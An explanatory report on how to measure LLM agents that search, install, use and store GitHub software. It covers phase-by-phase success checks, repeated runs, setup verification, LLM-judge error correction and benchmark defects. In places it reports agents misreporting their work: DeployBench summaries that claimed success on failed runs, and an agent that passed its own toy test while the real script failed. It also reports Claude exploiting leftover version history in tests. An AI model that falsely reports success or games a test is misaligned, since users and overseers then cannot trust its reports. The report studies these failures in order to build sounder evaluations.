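# Measuring the phase-by-phase success of LLM agents on software tasks over repeated runs

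## Agents that find, install, use and keep software tools

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model works on a request by issuing commands, reading the results and issuing more commands. Some agents use commands to add to their own tools. When a request needs specialist software, they search a public code-hosting site such as GitHub for a suitable repository (a project's source code and documentation), install it, run it on the user's data and save the installation for later requests. *GitAgent* (Lyu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that did this in four phases. The experiment was small, but it measured how often each phase succeeded and ran every request several times, both of which are necessary in a test of such an agent.

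Testers have to decide what counts as success in each phase, how many runs to do, and how to report results that vary between runs. These decisions depend on one another. A lax success criterion inflates success rates however many runs there are, and even under a strict criterion, a single run can mislead because the agent may have succeeded or failed by luck.

### The agent loop

A *harness* is ordinary software around the model that passes it text and carries out the commands in its replies. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) define a coding agent as an LLM in a loop with tools and a goal, and break the loop into steps. The harness sends the model the task description and scans the reply for tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format, such as an instruction to list the files in a folder. It may ask the user for permission before running a sensitive command.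 It runs the command, adds the output to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back to the model. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) reports that one request to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and that the loop ends when the model returns a message to the user instead of another call.

Lyu and colleagues write the loop as two equations:

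Aᵢ = M(Q, A₁, O₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁)

Oᵢ = E(Aᵢ)

Q is the user's request, M is the model with its instructions, Aᵢ is the agent's i-th action, E is the environment where the action takes effect, and Oᵢ is the resulting output. Each action depends on the complete history before it, so a wrong file path or a chance difference in wording at step 3 is still part of the model's input at step 30.

An agent's final message proves only that its loop has ended. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, when the outcome that matters is whether the database contains a reservation. A benchmark therefore needs a *phase check*, a test of whether a phase succeeded that doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

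A *task* is one request with a defined starting state and a defined test of success. Lyu and colleagues call it a query. A *run* is one complete attempt by one agent at one task, from a fresh start. Anthropic calls this a trial. A *phase* is one of the ordered parts of a task, and a run achieves *end-to-end success* when it passes every phase the task requires. The word "agent" covers the model and the harness together, so a success rate describes the pair, and the same model in a new harness is a new agent.

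### One request through four phases

One example request in the GitAgent paper is to detect structural variation in a gene sequence. Structural variants are large differences between one genome and a reference genome, such as a missing or duplicated stretch of DNA. To find them, a language model needs a program that analyses sequencing data.

GitAgent begins with the *search* phase. It first compares the request with the descriptions of any repositories it stored after earlier tasks. If none fits, it searches GitHub, by name if the request names a repository. The structural-variation request names none, so the model proposes a list of GitHub topic labels and GitAgent retrieves the repositories that carry them. The model then reads each candidate's README, the introductory documentation, and answers yes or no on whether the repository suits the request, with a reason. It is told to answer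 "no" if the README lacks command-line instructions for the job. Sniffles, a program that detects structural variants in long-read sequencing data, would be a good result. In the experiment, however, all three Sniffles queries name the program, so they tested only the easier search by name.

*Setup* takes place inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and software packages. GitAgent copies the repository into the container and looks for a Dockerfile, a script that builds the environment. If there is none, it follows the README, installing packages and downloading data. When something breaks, it can search the repository's pull requests, in which programmers propose changes to the code. For example, the Dockerfile in a photo-restoration repository pointed to a base image that no longer existed. GitAgent found a pull request with a replacement, edited the Dockerfile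 and built the container.

In the *apply* phase, GitAgent uses the installed software to answer the request. Lyu and colleagues trace one Sniffles run command by command. The command to download the sequence data failed because the container lacked curl, a standard download program. GitAgent installed curl, repeated the command and fetched about 1.5 gigabytes of data. It then adapted the example command in the README and ran Sniffles, which wrote 921 structural variants to an output file. GitAgent installed curl during apply, although installing software belongs to the setup phase, so a benchmark has to define the boundary between the two phases before it can score either.

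In the last phase, *store*, GitAgent saves the container as a Docker image, a snapshot from which it can later start an identical container. It keeps the image with a description of what the repository does and notes on how to use it efficiently, both written by the model.

If a later request calls for the same software, GitAgent can find the stored copy during search, load it and go straight to the apply phase. This saves the user work but makes testing harder, because a run that skips setup has neither passed nor failed that phase. An agent with Sniffles already in its store also has an easier task than one with an empty store, even if the requests are identical, so the definition of a task includes the starting state. The search traces in the paper begin with no stored repository, but Lyu and colleagues do not state whether they emptied the store before every run.

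### The 2023 experiment

Lyu and colleagues chose four repositories from fields where they judged that a language model alone could not do the work: Qlib, a platform for quantitative investment research; Bringing-Old-Photos-Back-to-Life, which restores damaged photographs; AiZynthFinder, which plans the synthesis of chemical compounds; and Sniffles. They report writing 30 queries, with 12 for the photo software, 8 for Qlib, 7 for AiZynthFinder and 3 for Sniffles. Some queries are nearly identical; for example, two of the photo queries ask for the restoration of the same file in almost the same words.

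The researchers used gpt-4-32k, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, as it stood on 8 December 2023. They set its temperature, which controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next word, to 0.6. At that setting, the same input can produce different replies.

To end a phase, the agent had to call a function named Submit. The researchers then checked whether it had done the work. They ran each of the 30 queries five times, for a total of 150 runs, and scored all four phases. They said they would report the average and standard deviation of the success rate.

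A later revision of the 2023 paper *Enhancing Open-Domain Task-Solving Capability of LLMs via Autonomous Tool Integration from GitHub* renamed GitAgent to OpenAgent and enlarged the test to 339 queries on 21 repositories. Far stronger agents have appeared since. Anthropic reports that scores rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents real issues from Python projects and checks their solutions with the projects' tests. Such agents are also used outside research. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 22% to 29% of the 128,018 GitHub projects in their sample had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

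*ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that also turns repositories into lasting tools. The system finds scientific repositories, sets them up and exposes their functions for any agent to call. It converted 75 of 122 repositories (61.5%) after three rounds of automatic repair. In a separate test of later use, agents with the tools completed 84.0% of tasks on average. Multiplying the two percentages would not give an end-to-end rate, because the second test drew on all 122 repositories, including those that human engineers had finished after the system failed.

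### What one score and one run leave out

Users care most about end-to-end success, but a pass or fail result does not show which phase failed. An agent that never finds the right repository can have the same final success rate as one that always finds it but then misuses it, and the two need different fixes.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures both partial and full success on 106 office tasks in web applications, each divided into checkpoints. In the May 2026 results, the agent with the highest partial score, built on Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9% of the weighted checkpoint credit but completed only 3.8% of the tasks.

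Two reported cases, both with Claude Opus 4.6, would look identical in a table of final scores. In one, the agent processed an expense claim across three applications and earned 16 of 20 points. Its one genuine error was dating a bill 19 March instead of 20 March. It noticed the mistake and tried to correct it, but did not confirm that the correction had worked, and still gave the right date in its closing summary. In the other case, the agent earned 8 of 33 points. It created a customer record under a contact person's name when the task called for a company. The check on that record was worth one point, but the same mistake caused four later checks on invoices, a payment and a balance to fail, which were worth nine points together.

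A partial score can also include more failed checks than the agent made mistakes, as the five failed checks in the second case show. The same can happen with phases. An agent that chooses a repository without the necessary function may install it correctly and fail only when it tries to use it. Phase results are therefore best read in order, to find the earliest phase that went wrong.

Repeating each task shows how much an agent's score varies between runs, but most papers on agents report a score from one run per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that such single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run selected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that many published improvements are no larger than 2 or 3 points, which is within that spread, but cautions that the spread may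 differ on other benchmarks and needs to be measured separately for each.

Single runs also hide whether an agent's failures are consistent or random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Suppose one agent always passes the same six of ten tasks and fails the other four, while another has a 60% chance of passing each task. Both may score six out of ten on a single pass through the benchmark. The difference is plain by the fifth pass, and it matters in use because a user can learn not to give the first agent the four tasks it cannot do.

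### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluations of language models are experiments, but that the people who write them have largely ignored the methods other sciences use to analyse experiments. The basic quantities can be worked out by hand.

Suppose an agent attempts the structural-variant task five times and scores 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, where 1 is end-to-end success and 0 is failure. The *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by the number of attempts, 3/5 = 0.6, which is also the success rate.

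The *standard deviation* measures how far the scores spread around the mean. Each pass is 0.4 above the mean and each failure is 0.6 below it. The squares of the five distances add up to 1.2. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 1.2/4 = 0.3, and the square root of 0.3 is about 0.55. With a single run the divisor would be zero, so the spread can't be estimated from one run.

The *standard error* measures the uncertainty of the mean. It is the standard deviation the mean would have across many repeats of the five-run study. For independent runs, the usual estimate is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.55/√5, or about 0.24, so the success rate of 0.6 is a very rough estimate. Twenty runs with the same proportion of passes would reduce the standard error to about 0.11, but the standard deviation would stay near 0.5 because more runs do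 not make the agent more consistent.

A published standard deviation is hard to interpret without knowing which numbers went into it. The 0.55 above comes from five pass-or-fail results on one task. A tester who runs 30 tasks five times could instead compute the success rate across all 30 tasks for each run, then take the standard deviation of those five rates. This standard deviation would usually be much smaller, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out.

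*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The two can need different standard errors even when the success rate is the same. Running the structural-variant task five times, or five hundred, gives information only about that task, so estimating how the agent would handle other genetics software requires other tasks.

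## Deciding whether search and setup succeeded

GitAgent can call Submit to mark a phase complete even if the phase failed. Lyu and colleagues did their own checks, but their paper doesn't define success for any of the four phases. Anyone who repeats the experiment must decide which repositories count as correct and how much of the software has to work for setup to count as done.

Agents often report success when they have failed. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had agents install the software behind published research papers on fresh cloud machines and write a summary of the result. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent chose to stop before reaching a time or step limit. The summary reported success in 60 of those 102 runs and partial success in another 32. A benchmark that relied on the summaries would have scored the 60 as passes. The summary's verdict is still worth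 recording next to the check's result, because a report of partial success warns users to look further, and a false report of success may lead them to build on software that doesn't work.

### Which repository counts as correct

The easiest way to score a search is with an answer key. The benchmark's designers write each request with one repository in mind, and the search passes if the agent picks it. A program can make the comparison and will give the same result every time. Lyu and colleagues scored searches this way in OpenAct, the benchmark in the 2025 version of their paper, counting a search as successful if the agent got "the correct repositories".

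An answer key can mark a good choice of repository as wrong. OpenAct's 21 repositories include two Python libraries for chemistry, ChemFormula and chemlib, and both can calculate a compound's molar mass from its formula. Suppose a user asks for the molar mass of caffeine and the key lists only ChemFormula. If an agent finds chemlib, installs it and returns the right answer, 194.19 grams per mole, its search still counts as a failure. The run then fails the first phase and passes the later ones, which makes the phase results hard to combine. A key that compares web addresses would even mark an exact copy of ChemFormula under another account as wrong.

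A fairer criterion accepts any repository that can do the job, but testers have to find out which ones can. For a request written around Qlib, GitAgent chose vnpy, a quantitative-trading project. The vnpy README mentions quantitative analysis, but the project does not suit research that calls for a specific model, such as an LSTM neural network. A tester who judged by the README could make the same mistake as the agent. It is safer for testers to install each plausible alternative themselves, try it on the request and add it to the list of accepted answers if it works. If they relied on the agent's installation, they would mistake a failed setup for a failed search.

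Either criterion can include a limit on time or on the number of candidates. Without a limit, an agent that reads 200 READMEs before choosing a repository scores as well as one that reads two, though the user waits longer and pays for more model calls. A limit on candidates tests how well the agent narrows them down. A time limit is closer to what users care about, but it also penalises the agent for a slow connection to GitHub. Lyu and colleagues state no limit for OpenAct, so its search rates don't measure how efficiently the agent searched.

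### How hints changed search success in OpenAct

OpenAct covers seven fields, including finance, chemistry, bioinformatics and security analysis. Lyu and colleagues graded each repository separately on how hard it is to set up and to use. They rated Pyflowchart, which draws flowcharts from Python code, easy on both and Qlib hard on both. They wrote 113 base queries and confirmed that each could be solved with its target repository. They then made three versions of each query, with an explicit hint about the repository, an implicit hint or no hint, for a total of 339. They also scored whole runs on a ten-point scale.

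The agent found the target repository for 96% of queries with an explicit hint, 66% with an implicit hint and 32% with no hint. The underlying requests were the same in all three cases, so the explicit hint raised the success rate by 64 percentage points over no hint. A benchmark that used only explicit hints would therefore greatly overstate how well the agent finds repositories without them.

Part of the drop may come from the answer key. Chemlib is a wrong answer if the request points to ChemFormula, but it is just as good if the request only asks for a molar mass, and it is marked wrong in both cases. The 32% is therefore the share of unhinted searches that found the target. The share that found something usable could be higher, but measuring the difference would require checking the rejected repositories.

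The overall search rate also depends on the mix of hints, and is about 65% with equal numbers of the three versions. A benchmark should therefore report a separate search rate for each kind of request. The unhinted rate is the most relevant to users who don't know which software they need.

### From a clean exit to a working program

Setup starts from a given repository, and evaluators must decide how much of it has to work. Their checks vary in strictness, roughly from requiring that a script end without an error to requiring that a program do a chosen job.

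**Clean exit.** When a command ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and zero means that it reported no error. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an exit code of zero is weak evidence that setup succeeded. An agent writes an installation script for each of 329 Python repositories and 665 Java or Kotlin repositories, and the benchmark runs each script in a fresh container before making a further check. The best agent, built on GPT-4o, wrote scripts that exited with zero for 310 of the 329 Python repositories, but only 22 of the 329 (6.7%) passed the further check. Eliseeva and colleagues also wrote a fixed installation script for the Java and Kotlin projects and excluded every repository that it could set up. The script still exited with zero on 656 of the 665 that remained.

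A command can also exit without errors after installing the wrong version of a program. In one case, an agent setting up DataHub, a project with Java, Python and web components, successfully installed version 17 of Node, the program that runs DataHub's web tools. Seven commands later, the web interface failed to start because Node 17 comes with a security library that no longer supports an older method the interface needed.

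**Resolved imports.** For Python, EnvBench also runs Pyright, a program that reads the source code without running it and lists any imported packages it can't find. A repository passes if the list is empty. This check can catch omissions that an exit code doesn't reveal. For example, one script installed tablib, a library for tabular data, without error but left out its optional dependencies. However, because Pyright never runs the code, it can't detect a missing data file or a broken graphics driver.

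The Pyright check can also fail a sound installation. Two experienced Python developers wrote setup scripts for 30 of the repositories. All 30 scripts exited with code zero, but only 20 repositories passed the check. Some projects still contained Python 2 imports that can't be satisfied in Python 3, and others chose their imports at runtime, which Pyright can't follow. If those 30 are typical, even an expert may be unable to pass about a third of the Python benchmark.

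EnvBench checks the setup of Java and Kotlin repositories by compiling their code. The best agent passed on 196 of the 665 repositories (29.5%). Successful compilation shows that the necessary libraries are present and compatible with the code, but not that the program will start, since it may still lack a database or a configuration file. The 29.5% may also mix two standards, because EnvBench uses both Gradle and Maven, and Gradle's build command normally runs a project's tests while Maven's compile command does not.

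Most mature projects come with automated tests. The Python tool pytest can collect these tests, which means loading the test files and listing the tests in them without running any. Loading a file executes its import statements, so collection catches packages that are present but broken. It misses faults in the functions the tests call, because the tests don't run.

Running the project's tests gives better evidence that setup succeeded, but a benchmark then has to decide how many must pass. Requiring all of them would penalize the agent for any bugs in the project's own code, while requiring only one could accept a mostly broken setup. The benchmark could instead compare the numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests with those from a known good installation. Even if every test passes, the program itself may not start, because tests often replace databases and outside services with simple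 stand-ins.

*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a setup agent of the same name and classes environments as installable, testable or runnable. An environment is runnable if the main program or a test of the whole system works. On 122 Python repositories, the agent reached the testable level in 110 but the runnable level in only 55. On another 40, it reached those levels in 34 and 25. Some of the repositories that fell short of runnable may be libraries with no main program to start, which would make the gap between testing and running look larger than it is.

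The definitions of the levels are also lenient. One successful command is enough to reach a level, and even printing a program's version number counts as a test. HerAgent itself collects the commands from the repository's files, so the check is not fully independent of the agent.

The strongest check runs the software on a job that matters. For each of the 51 tasks in DeployBench, Wang and colleagues wrote a hidden test that runs a short version of an experiment from that task's paper. A general scan first looks for crashes, compilation errors and missing packages, and a task-specific check then looks for the results the experiment should produce. Of the 181 failed runs, 99 passed the general scan but failed the task-specific check.

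One of those runs involved AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model to a new task by training a small number of added parameters. The agent, built on GPT-5.3-Codex, installed the project's own library, wrote a small test around a toy model, saw it pass and reported success. The hidden test, which called for running the project's training script on 64 examples for three steps, stopped because a package the script needed was missing. The instructions asked agents only to "run a simple test", which may partly explain why their checks differed from the hidden ones.

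A function check covers only the functions someone chose to test, and people have to write it by hand, which is one reason DeployBench has 51 tasks and EnvBench has 994. A function check can also blur the line between the setup and apply phases, since running a paper's experiment already uses the software. For an agent like GitAgent, a sensible setup check would run the software on a small standard input. For example, the benchmark could have Sniffles analyse a short file with one known structural variant and leave the user's own data for the apply phase.

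### Definitions and scores in recent benchmarks

In DeployBench, agents passed between 7.8% of tasks (GPT-5.4-Mini) and 51.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex), with DeepSeek-V4-Pro second at 47.1%. All the models used the same harness. Wang and colleagues also prepared a reference installation for every task, and all 51 passed the hidden tests, so no task was impossible. Easier checks on other benchmarks have produced much higher scores.

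*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, tests a redesigned version of the agent on four benchmarks, each with its own definition of success. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4, where a repository counts as a success if any of three runs passed.

| Benchmark | Repositories | Setup succeeds if | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench | 50, in 14 programming languages | the project builds and its tests give the expected numbers of passes, failures and skips | 80.0% |
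| SetupBench, repository tasks | 54, in 7 language ecosystems | a command chosen for the project reports success | 90.7% |
| Repo2Run-Bench | 420, all Python | the container builds and pytest can collect or run the tests | 94.0% |
| Installamatic-Bench | 40, all Python | the container runs the tests and at least one passes | 92.5% |

The lowest score comes from the benchmark that requires the test results to match. That fits the idea that stricter checks produce lower scores, but this benchmark also covers the most programming languages, so its projects may be harder to install.

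*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to check whether setup succeeded. A "prosecutor" model inspects the finished container by importing the main packages, trying commands from the README and running the tests, then lists any faults it finds. A "judge" model checks each fault with one or two commands of its own, and the setup fails if the judge confirms any of them. Only faults caused by the installation count, so an agent doesn't lose credit for a bug in the project's own code.

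On 100 Python repositories from EnvBench, their agent, also called SetupX, passed 92% and Claude Code passed 73%, both using the same model. The examiners used that model too, so they may miss the same faults as the agent. The judge also considers only the faults the prosecutor lists, so a fault the prosecutor overlooks can't lower the score. SetupX also had the advantage of a store of advice, which its designers built partly from earlier verdicts by the same kind of examiners. They removed the advice that came from the 100 test repositories. Without the store, SetupX passed 82%.

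Zhou and colleagues also compared the verdicts with the success signals of three specialised setup tools, and found that success rates were 23 to 52 percentage points higher by the tools' own signals. The gap was largest for the EnvBench tool, at 90% by its own signal against 38% by the verdicts. Zhou and colleagues describe the 90% as the result of static analysis in one place and as a status code in another. A status code seems more likely, given how few repositories passed the import check in the other studies.

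### Why scores from different checks cannot be compared

A score can depend more on how success is checked than on which agent is tested. The same EnvBench scripts score 94% when judged by exit code and 7% when judged by resolved imports. The February version of HerAgent scores 90% on 122 repositories when success means the repository is testable, but 45% when it means the repository is runnable.

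Published comparisons sometimes apply different checks to different agents. The February paper on HerAgent reports that its own agent succeeded on 110 of 122 repositories and an older agent, Repo2Run, on 109. Li and colleagues counted HerAgent's successes by their testable level, which a single command can satisfy. They counted Repo2Run's by whether the container built and pytest collected the tests without errors. The two agents also had different numbers of attempts. Given these differences, a lead of one repository does not show which agent is better.

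Two results on Python repositories from EnvBench are even further apart, but they come from different tests. SetupX passed on 92% of 100 repositories, as judged by the two examiner models. The February version of HerAgent passed on 42 of 96, or 44%, under the import check, which even the expert scripts passed only two-thirds of the time. The agents also used different models and different selections of repositories. The import check is lower on the ladder because it is weaker evidence that a program works, but it can still be harder to pass.

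A fair comparison applies the same checks to every agent's finished environments. Since installation takes most of the time, a benchmark can run several checks on each environment with little extra time and publish a pass rate for each check. Readers could then see whether one agent leads on every check or only on the weaker ones.

### The live container or a clean replay

Benchmarks also differ in which environment they check. DeployBench examines the live machine in which the agent worked, and SetupX accepts a snapshot of the live container. EnvBench replays the agent's installation script in a clean container, and the final version of HerAgent accepts its own work only after a successful replay.

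The two methods can give very different results. In an experiment on the 54 SetupBench repositories, Li and colleagues changed HerAgent to repair problems in the live container without saving the repairs to its script. It then passed its own checks on 66.7% of the repositories in the live container but on only 37.0% after a clean replay, because the live containers depended on changes missing from the script. Only 25.9% passed SetupBench's own check, so the agent's checks were also too weak. With repairs saved to the script, HerAgent passed its own checks on 96.3% of the repositories both live and on replay, and SetupBench's check on 90.7%.

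A replay therefore tests both how well the agent did the work and how well it recorded it. The harness, rather than the model, may do the recording. In EnvBench, the harness for the best agent builds the script from the commands that exited with status zero. If a command installed three packages and failed on the fourth, the three remain in the live container, but the script omits the command, so the replay doesn't install any of them. A working environment can then fail the benchmark because of how the harness assembles the script.

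Replays also take time, and because they download packages again, a script that worked in March may fail in June if a package has changed. Some software needs more than a container, such as the five DeployBench tasks that require the agent to build a Linux kernel and start it in a virtual machine.

Whether to check the live container or replay the setup script depends on what the user will keep. GitAgent saves the container and reuses it, so its setup check should examine the live container. If users need to rebuild the software on other machines, the script has to work from a clean start, which only a replay can test. A benchmark that can run both checks should report their results separately.

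## Deciding whether use and storage succeeded

Even when Sniffles is installed correctly, an agent can run it on the wrong file, choose the wrong options or misread the output. A check on the apply phase therefore has to establish that the software ran and that the result answers the request. The store phase needs its own check because a saved image is useful only if a later run can find and use it.

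### A finished run and a correct result

*GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures execution and correctness separately on 54 tasks, such as colouring a photograph or removing noise from a recording. Each task comes with one of 18 GitHub repositories. A run counts as completed if the output file exists, isn't empty and is in a format that the test script can read. It passes if the output also meets a quality standard written for that task. For a noisy speech recording, the standard might be a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 15 decibels and a score of at least 2.0 on PESQ, a measure of how good speech sounds to a listener.

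The best agent, Claude 3.7 in the OpenHands harness, completed 72.22% of runs and passed 48.15%, so a third of the runs that produced a readable file didn't produce a good enough one. The gap was wider in *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), where agents modernise existing projects. Their code compiled at least 95% of the time, but average pass rates ranged from 30.4% to 48.2%.

*SUPER* (Bogin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared three checks on agents that run experiments from machine-learning repositories. The strictest compares the agent's final numbers with an expert's. A more lenient check looks for landmarks, which are outputs such as "training completed" that show a step ran, though a training script with the wrong settings prints that message too. On 152 sub-problems, the best agent reached 74.9% of the landmarks but got only 46.1% of the answers right.

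The check that takes the least work tests only whether the main script ran for a minimum time without an error. It agreed with the landmarks in 90% of cases but with the correctness of the answer in only 69%. It wrongly rejected some scripts that produced the right answer and then crashed while drawing a figure, and wrongly accepted others that ran past the minimum time and failed later.

### Exact answers, tolerances and output files

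A single number is the easiest output to check, but a test that requires an exact match can fail a correct answer over rounding. Anthropic describes a case from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. The expected answer was 96.124991…, and the grader rejected 96.12. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark, then 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness. Because the harness also changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from fairer grading.

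A numerical tolerance solves the rounding problem. Bogin and colleagues accept any answer within 0.01 of the expert's, so 96.12 would have passed. They also ran each expert solution several times to confirm that its results stayed within that margin. But the right tolerance depends on the quantity. A margin of 0.01 is far too wide for a probability of 0.004 and needlessly narrow for a portfolio worth thousands of dollars. The tolerance also has to allow for differences between sound tools, since two chemistry libraries may use slightly different atomic weights.

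Output files need tests that read their contents. Two correct Sniffles files can differ in the date or the command recorded at the top, so a byte-by-byte comparison would fail one of them. A better test extracts the variants and compares their type, position and length with the expected values, again within a tolerance. A restored photograph or a cleaned recording has no single correct version, so its test needs a quality threshold. That threshold affects the success rate. Ni and colleagues mention a PESQ threshold of 2.0 in one example and 1.5 in another, and a recording that scores 1.8 would pass only at 1.5.

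### How a judge's errors change the success rate

Some answers vary too much to grade with a fixed rule, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In OpenAct, GPT-4 compares the agent's final answer with an expert's to decide whether the query passed. It also uses the record of the run to score completeness out of ten. Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-4's grades exactly matched human grades on 105 of 120 queries (87.5%).

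The 87.5% appears to describe agreement on the ten-point scores, because the chart plots human scores against GPT-4's. Two graders can disagree on 7 or 8 out of ten and still agree that a run passed, so agreement on pass or fail may be higher, but Lyu and colleagues don't report it. The completeness score is also a lenient measure of correctness, because the judge's instructions allow four points for using the tool and deduct only one if the result is wrong.

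An agreement rate also leaves out which way the judge errs. *Sensitivity*, written q₁, is the share of truly successful runs that the judge passes. *Specificity*, written q₀, is the share of truly failed runs that it fails. If θ is the true success rate, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the measured rate p as:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al., 2025) gives the example of a judge that wrongly fails 10% of successes and wrongly passes 30% of failures. For an agent with a true success rate of 20%, this judge would report 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42, or 42%. The first term counts the successes that the judge passes, and the second counts the failures that it passes by mistake. At a true rate of 75% the two kinds of error cancel out, and at 95% the judge would report 87%. The judge also shrinks differences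 between agents, so an improvement from 20% to 30% would appear as a rise from 42% to 48%.

A judge's errors can make the measured pass rate too high or too low, depending on whether they are mostly false passes or false failures. In OpenAct's results, the agent had an average pass rate of 47.3% with GPT-4. Suppose the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts were wrong on 12.5% of runs. The true rate would be 34.8% if every error were a false pass, and 59.8% if every error were a false failure. If the two kinds were equally common, the true rate would still be 47.3%.

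A judge's lenient and strict errors sometimes roughly cancel out. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared a model judge with people on 128 runs by a phone agent, each scored on several criteria. The judge was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69. But a second automated judge was too lenient on 188 criteria, and its average score was 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people.

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

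θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In Lee and colleagues' example this gives (0.42 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.2, the correct figure. Testers have to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a sample of runs that people have also graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable for a weak judge. The denominator is then close to zero, so a small error in the estimates produces a large error in the result. The correction can also bias a comparison between two agents if testers use the same error rates for both but the judge is, say, more lenient towards one. It is safer for the human-graded sample to include runs from every agent being compared.

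Human grades contain errors too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed on 88.4% of pass-or-fail labels for phone agents before they discussed their disagreements. Some recent judges match human verdicts more often than that, and *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement on task success over 100 runs. Both papers use different tasks from OpenAct's, so their figures are only a rough standard for its 87.5%.

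Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible and with a model judge only where necessary. It also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, and using a separate judge for each criterion.

### Right answers without the tool

An agent can give a correct answer without using the repository. Lyu and colleagues gave the OpenAct queries to GPT-4 with no tools, and it passed 68.2% of those in chemistry, perhaps because it had learned facts such as the molar mass of caffeine in training. Their own agent, which used GPT-4 with access to GitHub, passed 34.9%, but it had many more chances to go wrong. In finance, bioinformatics and computer vision, GPT-4 alone passed none of the queries. A correct answer is therefore good evidence of tool use in those fields, but not in chemistry.

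Benchmark designers can choose requests that a model can't answer from memory. For Sniffles, they could create a new sequence file and plant structural variants in it. Private or very recent material also helps. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build 17 projects from scratch, cautions that pass rates on its 11 well-known projects are probably higher than they would be on unfamiliar ones.

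Testers can also inspect the record of commands to see whether the repository's code produced the answer. Ni and colleagues treat a task solved without its repository as a failure to follow instructions. A user who only wants a molar mass may not care where it came from, so it is useful to record correctness and tool use separately, and to count the apply phase as passed only when the answer is correct and the agent used the repository to get it. The check on tool use shouldn't require an exact series of commands, because Anthropic found that checks of that kind penalise agents for valid methods the designers hadn't expected.

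Other shortcuts come from the test environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Starting each run in a fresh environment prevents this.

### Defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0

Tests written in code produce false passes and false failures, as model judges do. Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains 89 command-line tasks, each with a reference solution and a test. Before its release, people and language models reviewed the tasks, and the designers looked for ways to cheat the tests. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues still found defects in 28 tasks (31%) in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026).

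Language models used bug reports and records of earlier runs to propose defects and repairs, and the benchmark's maintainers made the final decision. Human review was necessary because the maintainers repaired only 57.1% of the tasks the models flagged.

In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions didn't match the test. One test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the environment caused the defect, often because the task allowed too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

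Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and agents moved up to three places in the ranking, but the overall order barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Most of the change on the repaired tasks came from five of them, whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. On these five tasks, agents had often produced valid solutions that the old tests rejected.

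Some repairs made tests stricter by removing credit for false passes, and the two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. Tests that reject valid solutions lower scores most for agents that produce many valid solutions, so a defective benchmark can understate a strong agent's lead even when it ranks the agents correctly.

The time limit also affected the results. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark timed out. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in the Terminus-2 harness, but most of that gap disappeared when both had 32 times as much time. Benchmark developers should therefore publish the time limit as part of the definition of success and report timeouts separately from wrong answers.

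Tasks that use live GitHub repositories are especially at risk from changes in outside software. The model auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, so Buchanan and colleagues relied on rerunning the reference solutions. Testers can do the same before each round and set aside any task whose reference solution no longer passes.

### Three tests of storage

The weakest test of the store phase is whether an image exists. A program can check this in seconds by listing Docker's saved images. The image may still be incomplete, because Docker's command for saving a container leaves out data in attached storage volumes. The image of a photo-restoration program, for example, could lack its trained models if the agent had put them in a volume.

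A stronger test is to check that the image works. The tester deletes the original container, starts a new one from the image, and runs the software on the same small input used in the setup check. If the software passed during setup but fails now, the storage phase failed.

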